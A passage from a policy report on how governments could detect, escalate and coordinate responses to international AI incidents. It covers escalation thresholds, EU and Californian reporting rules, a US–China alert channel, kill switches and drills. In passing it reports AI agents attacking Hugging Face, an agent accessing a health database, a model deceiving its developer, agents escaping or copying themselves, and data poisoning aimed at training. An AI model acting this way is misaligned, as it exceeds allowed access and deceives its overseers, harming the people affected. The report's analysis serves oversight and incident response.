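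An AI incident could have a similar effect if it showed what a rival's models could do. The Hugging Face attack was a failure of control, but it showed a hacking ability that armed forces and spy agencies want. Chatham House notes that Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the US National Security Agency use Mythos against adversaries. A government could therefore respond to the same event by both demanding better safeguards from companies and spending more on its own offensive agents.

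The trigger might not even need to be important. Leicht cites the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model, whose wide release set off a media reaction far larger than the technical advance justified. Many Americans called it a "Sputnik moment".

#### Supply-chain pacts

Governments are already coordinating on AI against one another. In December 2025, the United States launched Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals. It had 24 signatories by the end of its second summit in June 2026. On 16 November, the United States, India and eight other countries signed a further declaration to protect AI supply chains (Deccan Chronicle, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* (2026) presents the declaration as a response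 to rivalry with China. The declaration sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026).

In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish China's own project, the World AI Cooperation Organization. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes how China also courts other countries with open-source AI. Some participants in the Brookings discussion dismissed the new organisation as mostly about image, since no Western country had joined. Several also worried that the American and Chinese projects together would divide AI governance into two camps. After an incident, each camp might share information with its own members first and treat the other camp as a suspect.

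The November meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen showed both cooperation and rivalry. Trump told the summit that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" of AI, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Days before Trump and Xi agreed on human involvement in military decisions, the United States announced new licensing rules to keep Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the rules to test the improvement in relations.

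### Would slowing down hand China the lead?

US senators argued about this question on 30 September 2026, four days after the US and China announced their incident channel, at a hearing on the Hugging Face attack. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, called recent incidents with AI agents "our warning shots" and said that "next time, we may not be so lucky".

The senators differed on how China would act, but not neatly along party lines. Gary Peters, a Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because a slowdown would hurt the United States if China did not impose similar limits. Joni Ernst, a Republican, wanted stronger safeguards but continued development. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," she said. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that China, which severely restricts the internet and social media, would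 let rogue agents operate unchecked in its own economy.

The disagreement depends on what China would do if the United States restrained its companies. If China would race regardless, as Ernst expects, even a frightening incident would give Washington little reason to slow down alone. If Gallego is right that the Chinese government has its own reasons to keep AI under control, an incident that alarmed both countries could lead each to tighten its own rules. They would not need a treaty or much trust to do this, although each would still want to know what the other was doing.

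Some evidence supports Gallego's view. Participants in the Brookings discussion noted that Chinese AI law already covers misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, but they disagreed on whether Chinese officials would take catastrophic risk seriously before seeing human-level AI. A government can also censor chatbots strictly while letting its laboratories and armed forces take risks, so censorship is weak evidence of caution in research.

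The subcommittee's Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, suggested making developers pay for the damage their systems cause, a measure that does not depend on China. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged senators to consider strict liability when AI agents injure people or damage critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a company has to pay even if nobody can prove it was careless. This could make American companies more cautious without an international agreement, but senators who fear losing the lead may object to the cost.

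### Could governments cut off AI as they cut off Russia?

The 2022 sanctions worked quickly because a few governments controlled the currencies and services that Russia needed. AI has similar chokepoints. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest circuits. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, according to figures from the UN scientific panel cited by Brookings.

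Cutting off cloud computing works faster than banning chip exports. A company that rents chips from Amazon, Microsoft or Google can lose access as soon as the provider closes its account. Chips already bought keep working, so an export ban mostly limits future growth. Freezing Russia's reserves and stopping the sale of machine parts differed in a similar way.

Governments can also act on hosted models, which users reach over the internet while the developer keeps the software. Anthropic cut off all users of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 within a day of receiving the Commerce Department's letter. The department already had authority over exports and did not need a new law or any ally's consent. If an incident came from one American model running on its developer's own computers, the US government could probably have the model taken offline worldwide just as fast.

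#### Restraining their own companies

In the Russian case, the coalition moved slowest on oil and gas, where sanctions would have hurt its own members. With AI, restrictions would mostly hurt the countries that control the chokepoints, because their companies build the leading models. Even mild measures meet resistance. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking developers to voluntarily submit their models for 30 days of safety testing before release. The period was reportedly cut from 90 days after lobbying, according to Chatham House.

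The action against Anthropic shows that the US government can restrain an American company, but it restricted access only to finished models, and Anthropic could continue to develop new ones. Chatham House points out that blocking a model just before its release does not slow development at the frontier.

American policy on chips has also moved in both directions. In May 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio acknowledged Trump's announcement that certain chips could be sold to China, according to Fudan University. Meanwhile, a House committee advanced a bill to align American and allied controls on chipmaking equipment. A coalition that cannot agree beforehand on which chips to withhold would have to decide during an emergency.

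#### Copies that nobody can recall

The comparison with Russia is weakest for models that have already spread. Foreign institutions could block Russia's reserves because they held them. A trained AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, fit in a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own hardware without permission from a bank, a cloud provider or the developer. A government can order its companies to delete their copies, but it cannot reach copies on private computers abroad.

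Some developers, especially in China, deliberately publish their weights. CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, expected Chinese systems to match Fable 5 within months, many of them with fewer safeguards, and noted that American export controls cannot reach them. Rivals can also imitate a model without stealing it, by training a new model on its answers (distillation). In a May 2026 report summarised by Fudan University, Anthropic called advanced chips essential for training frontier models, but warned that distillation, overseas computing and gaps in the export controls could still reduce the American lead over Chinese laboratories to a few months.

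Restricting chip supplies would still be useful after a model's weights leaked. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, while a single copy can run on one or a few servers. Cutting off supplies would therefore make it harder to build a successor or run very large numbers of agents, but it would do little to stop a small group that already had the weights and enough servers to run them.

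## Who would decide that an AI incident is an international emergency?

As of early December 2026, no official or organisation has the job of declaring an international AI emergency. WHO's director-general can declare an international emergency over a disease. The UN secretary-general or any member state can bring a threat to peace before the Security Council, and the Council could treat an AI incident as such a threat. But they can act only on what they know, and most of the evidence about an AI incident is usually on a company's computers. No rule requires anyone to share that evidence with every country that might be affected.

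### Where a warning can stop

A warning normally has to pass from a company to a national authority, and then to other governments. Sometimes the company sends no warning because it does not notice the problem. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes a Russian influence campaign that planted false stories online for AI models to absorb in training. The campaign produced no signal in any developer's systems, and only intelligence services, journalists and media auditors detected it.

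A company that notices a problem can treat it as an internal matter. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced its own system for tracking and disclosing cases of misalignment, and published six reports of worrying behaviour, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Under a voluntary system like this, the company decides which cases to disclose.

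An authority that receives an incident report may not see its importance or may keep it secret for security reasons. The public may then hear about the incident late, as Australians did when they learned in September that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health database.

Public databases are too slow to fill the gap. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that scans more than 150,000 news articles a day. The monitor takes one to four days to process an event, favours English-language outlets and does not verify news reports. The AI Incident Database, the largest public collection, adds most entries weeks or months after the event. Gomez and colleagues cite a finding that more than a third of recent incidents have no known developer, so investigators may not know which company to ask.

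### How health and nuclear officials raise the alarm

Under the International Health Regulations, every country has a National Focal Point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour. When officials learn of an unusual outbreak, they have 48 hours to assess it by asking four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
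- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours. It must always report smallpox, SARS, wild-type polio and new subtypes of human influenza, whatever the answers. It doesn't have to establish the cause first. WHO's director-general then decides whether the event is an international emergency, normally after hearing from a committee of experts.

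This procedure sets a lower threshold for notifying WHO than for declaring an international emergency, and different people make the two decisions. WHO can also pick up reports from other sources and ask the government concerned to confirm them, which makes it harder for that government to stay silent.

In the nuclear system, nobody declares an international emergency. The notification convention that followed Chernobyl requires a warning only when radioactive material from an accident could cross a border and affect another country's safety. Even a severe accident requires no warning if its effects stay within one country. Each government that receives a warning decides how to respond.

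The International Nuclear Event Scale, which runs from level 1 (an anomaly) to level 7 (a major accident), is a separate tool for informing the public. The separation is useful because severity ratings can change. Japan's regulator rated Fukushima at level 4 the day after the accident, at level 5 within a week, and at level 7 only after a month. A duty that depended on the final rating would have taken effect far too late.

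Both systems benefit from evidence that a government cannot easily hide. Patients turn up in foreign hospitals, and Swedish workers detected fallout from Chernobyl before Moscow admitted to an accident. But other countries have no instrument that would detect the theft of a model's weights.

### A proposed test for AI incidents

An escalation threshold is an agreed criterion that moves an incident from national handling to international coordination. Gomez and colleagues designed thresholds for AI by comparing EU and Californian law with rules from health, nuclear safety, finance, aviation and other fields. They chose eight criteria, arranged them in a flowchart, and tested it on ten documented incidents, changing the facts to see when the result would change.

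The flowchart has three possible results. Escalation means that governments mobilise together. An alert means that they share information or offer technical help. Otherwise there is no international action. The questions run in this order:

1. **Was AI a cause?** Doubtful cases stay in the process while investigators gather evidence.
2. **Is the system's use within scope?** The proposal excludes no field.
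3. **Has an immediate trigger occurred?** There are three: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; uncontained theft of a dangerous model's weights; and a developer that cannot confirm it is able to correct or shut down its system. Any of them leads to escalation, even if nobody has been hurt.
4. **Is the incident part of a pattern?** Assessors add together the harm from incidents that share a root cause. The time window is about 30 days for a shared technical component, 60 days for similar uses or victims, and 90 days for the same behaviour in different models.
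5. **How severe is the harm?** Level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) on a five-level scale leads to escalation.
6. **Does the harm cross borders?** Confirmed harm in two countries leads to escalation. So does harm that is still spreading abroad, if it is irreversible or if another country must act to contain it. Other harm that is spreading abroad leads to an alert.
7. **Has a contained incident done permanent damage that affects other countries?** If so, it leads to escalation.
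8. **Was it a near miss?** An alert follows if the harm would have reached level 4 or 5 and the same failure could occur in other developers' systems or in other countries.

The immediate triggers resemble WHO's list of diseases that countries must always report. The argument for them is that a developer can see that someone has stolen its model, but usually not what the thieves do with it. If the rules require proof of harm, the warning may come after the best time to act.

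Assessors judge permanence by asking whether anyone can halt the harmful process, regain control of the system, restore its technical state, and return society to its earlier condition. For each of these they estimate *D*, the share of the change that nobody can undo, from 0 for fully reversible to 1 for permanent. If nobody can regain control, *D* is also 1 for technical and social recovery. Since *D* is rarely known at first, assessors start with the highest value that fits the evidence and revise it later. This follows an argument from environmental economics that when damage may be permanent and better information is coming, it is worth giving something up to keep options open.

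In the tests, five of the ten incidents led to escalation, two to alerts and three to no action. The sexualised images that Grok produced show why the question about patterns matters. Each image alone fell below the threshold, but Grok made about 6,700 an hour at the peak, and together they crossed it. The authors chose the cases and applied the criteria themselves, so the tests are better evidence of which questions are hard to answer than of how often the answers would be wrong.

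The proposal is inconsistent in two ways. Its stated purpose is to escalate incidents only when a national response is not enough, yet severe harm leads to escalation even if one country could deal with it alone. Its treatment of military AI is also inconsistent. The flowchart does not exclude any field, but the authors cited a military exemption when they discarded a case about Israel's reported use of AI to select targets, even though they considered it the most severe of the ten cases.

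It also leaves open who would answer the questions. A company can usually spot repeated failures of its own software, but spotting the same behaviour in several companies' models requires a central body that receives reports from all of them, and no such body exists.

### An invented case: the hospital agent

Suppose a Canadian company sells an AI agent that manages drug doses in hospitals. After an update on a Monday, the agent enters wrong doses at 30 Canadian hospitals. Six patients fall ill and later recover. Hospitals in Germany and Kenya have installed the same update but have reported no harm. Many customers run the agent on their own servers, where the company cannot switch it off.

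AI is probably a cause, although staff may also have made mistakes. Hospitals are within scope, but the immediate triggers are harder to apply. The shutdown trigger applies if read literally, because the developer cannot stop the copies on customers' servers. But that reading would cover almost any incident involving a downloadable model. Assessors might decide that control is not lost, since hospital staff can turn the agent off.

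They then find that a Canadian clinic reported the same fault 12 days earlier, while testing the update. This is within the 30-day window, so they count the two incidents together. The harm is still only level 3, because the patients needed treatment but recovered.

The cross-border question decides this case. Nobody has confirmed harm in a second country, but the faulty agent is still running in Germany and Kenya, and only people there can turn it off, so the incident leads to escalation. If the company could disable every copy remotely and the harm were reversible, the incident would lead to an alert instead.

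On the first day, perhaps only the company knows where its software is running. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado recommend working out in advance who can observe each stage of an incident. In this case, the most urgent evidence is the customer list, which companies usually keep confidential.

### What the EU and California require

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Status |
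|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | In force since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Originally due to start in August 2026 |
| EU cybersecurity directive (NIS2) | Operators in sectors such as energy and health | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report in a month | National laws due by October 2024 |
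| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since January 2026 |

The start of Article 73 is uncertain because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main rules on high-risk systems, until December 2027 for many of those systems. The cybersecurity directive does not mention AI specifically, but it might require a hospital attacked by an AI agent to send a warning within a day. It also gives EU countries a way to coordinate when an attack seriously affects two or more of them.

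The European and Californian rules differ on which incidents developers should report. Under the EU's code, a developer should report stolen model weights within five days. California requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury. California's threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident.

California's law also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. This category is probably the closest to what OpenAI's agents did in July. But the law exempts deception in tests designed to produce it, and lawyers could disagree about whether a hacking test qualifies.

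Neither law has a separate duty to report near misses. Under the EU's code, the AI Office can learn of them through a report on a serious incident, but some of that information may arrive only in the final report, up to 60 days after the company has resolved the incident.

Very little of this information has to leave the jurisdiction that collects it. National authorities in the EU pass reports to the Commission, which has no general duty to forward them to governments outside the EU. California's office may share reports with the federal government, but its annual public summary, due from 2027, will contain only anonymised totals. In the hospital case, none of these rules would require the Canadian company to warn Kenya.

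### Singapore's pilot and the search for a definition

At the leaders' meeting that Norway and Finland hosted on 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents. Participating countries would first agree on categories of incident and what to record about each one. They would then look for secure ways to collect and exchange reports, and decide later whether a wider system was workable.

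Wong pointed out that most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, although governments and businesses also encounter failures when they use them. The pilot would therefore take reports from users and include near misses that no current law covers. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) adds that participation would be voluntary and that exchanges would respect security and commercial sensitivities. Finland and Norway announced that experts from interested countries would continue the discussion, but they set no timetable, and their statement mentioned no decision to start the pilot.

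On 24 September, a Singaporean minister, Tan Kiat How, argued that countries with different regulations could still agree on incident reporting (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). In October, at a closed meeting held alongside a cybersecurity conference in Singapore, several countries asked OpenAI and Anthropic to report AI-driven attacks faster (Ng, 2026, *Singapore International Cyber Week*).

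Incident reporting has broad support in principle. According to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, OECD Secretary-General Mathias Cormann called coordinated transparency and incident reporting the most critical safety infrastructure to develop for frontier AI. The Paris Declaration (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026) refers to "the urgency of achieving tangible and immediate results" on incident reporting, but its signatories promised only to explore a mechanism.

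Countries that want to exchange incident reports must first agree on what counts as an incident. Bengio had asked the Security Council for such an agreement in September. The OECD counts only events that cause actual harm as incidents and calls those that could plausibly lead to harm "hazards". The AI Incident Database also accepts alleged harms and near-harms. A broad definition could produce more trivial reports than officials can handle, but a narrow one would miss the early signs of loss of control, such as an agent that tests its restrictions without breaking them.

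The count also depends on how officials define an incident. They could record the Grok images as one incident or as many thousands, and that choice could determine whether the case crosses a threshold.

### False alarms, secrets and silence

Serious emergencies are rare, so even careful assessors would raise many false alarms. Suppose authorities receive 1,000 reports a year and ten are real emergencies. If assessors catch all ten and wrongly escalate 2% of the rest, they will raise about 20 false alarms, twice the number of real emergencies. Starting from the worst case, as Gomez and colleagues recommend, would produce more false alarms. Governments might then stop paying attention to the alarms, and critics did accuse WHO of overreacting to the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic.

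Declaring an emergency too late can do more harm than declaring one too readily, as it did when WHO waited until August 2014 to declare one over Ebola in West Africa. The alert category is a sensible compromise, since it lets officials warn others without claiming there is a crisis. It would work only if governments did not treat every alert as a reason to ban a product.

Companies have commercial reasons to withhold the records that explain an incident. These records may reveal how a model works, who uses it and what it was trained on, or help someone sue. In international civil aviation, safety investigations reduce this problem because their sole purpose is to prevent accidents, without assigning blame. Airlines and pilots report more near misses as a result.

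The aviation model that Wong favours conflicts with the wish to hold AI companies liable. OpenAI already faces California's lawsuit over the July attack, and its lawyers will be wary of anything that could become evidence. Regulators could keep incident reports out of court while letting victims prove their case with other evidence, but companies might then report an incident mainly to shield it.

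Some details are dangerous to share. A report on how an agent escaped may describe a security hole that nobody has fixed, and a system with dozens of member governments would probably leak it. The EU's cybersecurity directive suggests a partial solution, since it requires a warning within 24 hours, well before the full report. An early AI warning could name the affected product and tell people to disconnect it, and the explanation of how the agent escaped could come later. But other governments would then have to act on a warning they could not check.

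A government may also expect reporting an incident to harm its own country. South Africa faced travel bans after its scientists reported the Omicron variant. If a country reported a dangerous AI failure, its companies could lose customers and its rivals could learn about those companies' weaknesses. Voluntary information sharing is least reliable in these cases, and a legal duty to report helps only if someone can find out that a government has broken it.

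Reports from users abroad would make it harder for a government to stay silent about an incident, much as WHO's use of outside sources does for disease outbreaks. But they would not reveal an incident inside a laboratory involving a model that nobody else has used. The United States government is best placed to know about such an incident for most of the leading models. It opposes giving international bodies authority over AI, and its new channel with China lets it share a warning if it chooses to.

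## What can be prepared before an incident?

After a serious AI incident, governments could lose weeks negotiating a text, passing laws and working out whom to call in other governments. They can do part of this work beforehand. By early December 2026, companies and government institutes had plenty of practice testing AI models, and the United States and China had agreed to set up an incident channel. But no group of governments had published an agreement on AI emergencies that was ready to sign, and few governments could order a company to stop running a model it had not released.

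### Draft agreements

Chatham House recommends "off-the-shelf" agreements, which diplomats draft in calm times and keep until a crisis creates the will to adopt them. They would first settle the core of each text, including the main duties, the wording and a general approach to states that break the rules. They would leave arguments over who pays and how much sovereignty states give up for later. Other parts would be modules for particular sectors or kinds of harm, so governments could pick the ones that fit the incident.

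The drafts would also contain red lines, which are agreed descriptions of unacceptable risk. A red line is like an escalation threshold that triggers a prepared action. For example, if a model helped someone design a biological weapon, governments might have to report the threat to one another immediately.

Chatham House cites the Kigali Amendment of 2016 as an example of preparing a text early. The amendment added hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners, to the Montreal Protocol, and the United States had led work on a full draft years before enough governments would accept it. But no disaster preceded the amendment, so it is weak evidence about how quickly governments coordinate after a shock. The Chernobyl conventions, which drew on guidelines the IAEA had already published, are a better precedent.

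Most published draft agreements on AI come from advocates. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty that would cap the computing power used to train models and require monitoring of large clusters of AI chips. Neither the United States nor China is close to accepting those terms. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no deadline for warning other countries about an incident. Governments still lack a short text on notification and assistance that both American and Chinese officials have read and commented on.

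Euronews reported that President Trump rejects global AI regulation, so American diplomats are unlikely to help draft limits on AI models. They might help draft a text on warnings, since the United States proposed the incident channel with China.

Drafting a treaty in advance saves negotiating time, but states still have to ratify it. They can shorten the wait by applying it provisionally before it enters into force. Governments applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade this way from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

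### Emergency powers and expert institutes

Standing authority lets a government intervene on the day it learns of an incident. Chatham House recommends national powers that take effect automatically when an incident meets defined conditions. Officials could then demand data from companies, temporarily restrict a system's operation and use their contacts abroad. Courts and legislatures would have to supervise these powers to prevent misuse.

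Some governments already have powers to restrict AI models. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used existing export controls to cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and enforcement is due to begin in August 2026. Both powers work best on released models, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in training and testing.

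Governments also need someone who can tell them whether the danger is real. AI security institutes are the obvious candidates, because they test models under agreements with developers and do research together. Chatham House wants governments to give them formal duties in a crisis and the money to carry them out. Britain created its institute as a research body without power over companies. Emergency duties would make such an institute more useful in a crisis, but companies might be warier of giving it voluntary access.

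The AI safety institutes already have an international network. Chatham House thinks it could host rapid-response teams, starting among allies that share intelligence. This is realistic, but China was not a founding member of the network, and a team of allied experts would be much less useful if the incident began in a Chinese laboratory.

International organisations can prepare without a new treaty. The Financial Stability Board could extend its crisis arrangements to market shocks caused by AI, and the UN's digital technology office could write a protocol for cross-border incidents. Neither step would give these organisations power over AI companies.

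### China's emergency plans

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025 a national standards committee, TC260, issued emergency guidelines for companies that run generative AI services. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and follow the four phases of Chinese emergency law: preparing for emergencies, watching for early signs of them, responding, and rebuilding afterwards.

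*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares this system with the safety policies of leading AI companies. In a frontier safety policy, a developer lists the dangerous abilities it will test for and the safeguards it will add if a model has them. For example, a company might test whether a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, and promise to protect the model better against theft if it can. Zhang and colleagues argue that deciding on safeguards in advance fits the first Chinese phase and that repeated testing fits the second. They recommend that Chinese regulators require such a policy from every developer of frontier models.

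TC260's safety framework and the American companies' policies both cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so American and Chinese officials could probably agree on a list of incidents that justify a call without agreeing on how to regulate AI.

The two systems are more alike on paper than in practice. Chinese rules have mainly dealt with content and ordinary security. A 2024 draft of one national standard told developers to pay attention to long-term risks such as self-replication, but the version issued in April 2025 does not require tests for dangerous abilities. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations.

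Companies elsewhere have also broken or weakened their promises. Twenty companies committed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks. By December 2025, eight of them had not done so, including all three Chinese signatories. In February 2026, Anthropic, which wrote the first frontier safety policy in 2023, dropped its commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It said that a company achieves little by stopping alone.

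Chinese regulators can move quickly at home. When an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw spread through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026, regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies. The national computer emergency team warned that the agent might misread instructions and delete emails or core production data. This was a domestic matter, so it did not test whether Beijing would warn anyone abroad.

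### What a US–China channel would need

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The two governments announced it within a week, which left little time to settle details. They kept chip export controls out of the proposal, so a trade dispute need not block a warning.

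The American announcement refers to "SI incidents", after Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", while the Chinese announcement refers to "AI incidents" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Both governments probably mean the same thing, but they still need a shared definition of an incident. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

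The United States and the Soviet Union settled such details when they set up the Moscow–Washington hotline. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials had needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of the Soviet leader's messages. The agreement of June 1963 therefore specified the equipment, the cable route and a backup radio link. The hotline used teleprinters rather than voice calls because written messages gave leaders time to think and made translation errors less likely.

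| Requirement | Moscow–Washington hotline | US–China AI channel, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Named contacts | Operators on duty day and night, who passed messages to the leaders | Not public |
| Message types | Free text in the sender's language | Not public |
| Authentication | Encryption keys that each side delivered through its embassy | Not public |
| Practice | Hourly test messages | A dialogue on AI, but no announced drills |

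An AI channel would benefit from stricter message formats than the hotline had. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create nuclear risk reduction centres, which exchange notifications in fixed formats that staff can translate quickly. An AI channel might need only four formats: a warning that a system is out of control, a question about whether a system belongs to the other side, a request to shut down particular servers, and an all-clear. Each message would state what the sender knows and how certain the sender is.

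Authenticating hotline messages matters more than it did in 1963, because AI can imitate voices and documents. A forged warning could start the kind of crisis the hotline is meant to prevent. The hotline should also run on equipment separate from ordinary government networks, in case the agents behind the incident have broken into those networks.

The staff in Washington would also need a way to hear quickly from American companies, because even a perfect line to Beijing is of little use if the developer consults its lawyers first and doesn't tell the government until three days later.

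None of these preparations can make the other side answer a call. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. The new AI dialogue could help them form that habit. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include exchanging methods for testing models before release. AsiaOne reported that Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in mid-December. That gave them an early chance to name the people who would answer calls in an emergency.

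### Tools for checking and stopping models

Governments will hesitate to restrict their own companies if they cannot tell whether rivals have done the same. The main obstacle to checking this is secrecy. Chatham House says that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes, and American companies guard these closely too. Verification would therefore have to show that a laboratory had stopped a training run without revealing how the model works.

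Chips that report where they are and how they are used might make this possible, but Chatham House says such technology does not yet exist at scale. In the meantime, independent testers could look for strange behaviour in public AI services, much as financial regulators watch markets before they inspect a firm. Such tests would miss models that a company uses only internally.

Stopping a model is easier if its developer runs it. Chatham House distinguishes circuit breakers, which interrupt a model when it is about to produce something dangerous, from kill switches, which pause or shut down the whole system. In a less serious case, Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people in February 2024 after it produced historically inaccurate pictures. Zhang and colleagues suggest that cloud providers could also watch for signs that a model is copying itself and cut off the computers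 it is using. Nobody has a comparable tool for copies on private machines.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

Software engineers handled a worldwide emergency in October 2026 without any agreement between governments. Security researchers using AI models from OpenAI and Google had found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. The flaws let attackers run their own code on a server without logging in. The researchers told PHP's maintainers privately, and those who knew were supposed to stay silent until Thursday 22 October, when the fixes would come out. This arrangement, called an embargo, is meant to give defenders a fix before most attackers know what to look for.

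The embargo on the PHP flaws broke on 20 October. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) describes an anonymous post, leaked screenshots of an attack tool and public confirmation by a security company. PHP's maintainers responded by releasing the fixes a day early. According to Daubois, the rumours were right about the severity of the flaws but wrong about most of the details that would have helped people protect themselves. Many posts recommended the same settings change but didn't mention the temporary fix that actually helped.

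Even before the leak, secrecy had not stopped all attempts to exploit the flaws. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports attempts on 17 October. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) also reports that a small team of maintainers had known about one bug for two years.

InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that once the fixes were out, website operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the new version and how to tell whether it had installed. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. Mass attacks began shortly after the release, according to Arghire. In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asked whether the episode had been a real emergency or an overreaction, which is hard to settle because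 nobody knows how much damage attackers would have done if operators had patched more slowly.

The case suggests that technical responders can work fast when they know one another and have a fix, but that secrets are hard to keep. If an embargo among security professionals can break two days early, a confidential warning to dozens of governments may stay secret for only hours. Officials should therefore write their public advice before they send the private warning, so that accurate instructions are ready when it leaks. An AI incident could also be harder to end, because engineers can correct a faulty line of code but may have no quick fix for an agent that pursues the wrong aims.

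### Exercises

In a tabletop exercise, officials act out an invented crisis and discover, for example, that two agencies each expect the other to make the first call. Chatham House runs such exercises and recommends them for AI. Zhang and colleagues suggest basing them on past incidents and near misses.

Nuclear officials have rehearsed their response to accidents for decades. The IAEA runs regular exercises under the conventions adopted after Chernobyl, and every few years it simulates a severe accident with dozens of countries. No publicly known equivalent for AI includes both the United States and China.

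Exercises help only if someone fixes the problems they reveal. In 2019 the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, which simulated an influenza pandemic that began in China. That October, a draft report described confusion over which agency was in charge. COVID-19 reached the United States three months later, before officials had fixed the problem.

### Could preparation make the response worse?

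One objection is that governments prepare for the last crisis. Britain's public inquiry into COVID-19 concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its plans assumed influenza. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in frontier safety policies, which work best against dangers that someone has thought to test for.

This is a good reason to prepare things that do not depend on the details of the incident. A list of contacts and a power to demand company records would be useful after either a biological attack or an escape by AI agents, but a treaty capping the size of training runs would do little about terrorists who had already downloaded a model. Western governments prepared some of the wrong sanctions before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, but the officials who had planned them were able to improvise better ones.

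The other objection is that prepared texts let advocates pass an old agenda while people are frightened. President Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act 45 days after the September 11 attacks, and it included surveillance powers that the Justice Department had wanted before the attacks. One of these powers let police search a property without telling the owner until afterwards, and they later used it mostly in drug cases.

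A proposal can be sound even if its advocates wanted it long before the incident. The 1999 convention on terrorist financing, for example, already had advocates before the Security Council borrowed from it. It is fairer to judge a measure by whether it would have prevented or limited the incident used to justify it. Lawmakers can judge this more easily if they have seen the text before, which is a reason for advocates to publish their drafts early. Early publication also gives opponents time to organise, so some advocates will be tempted to keep their drafts private.

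### An invented first week

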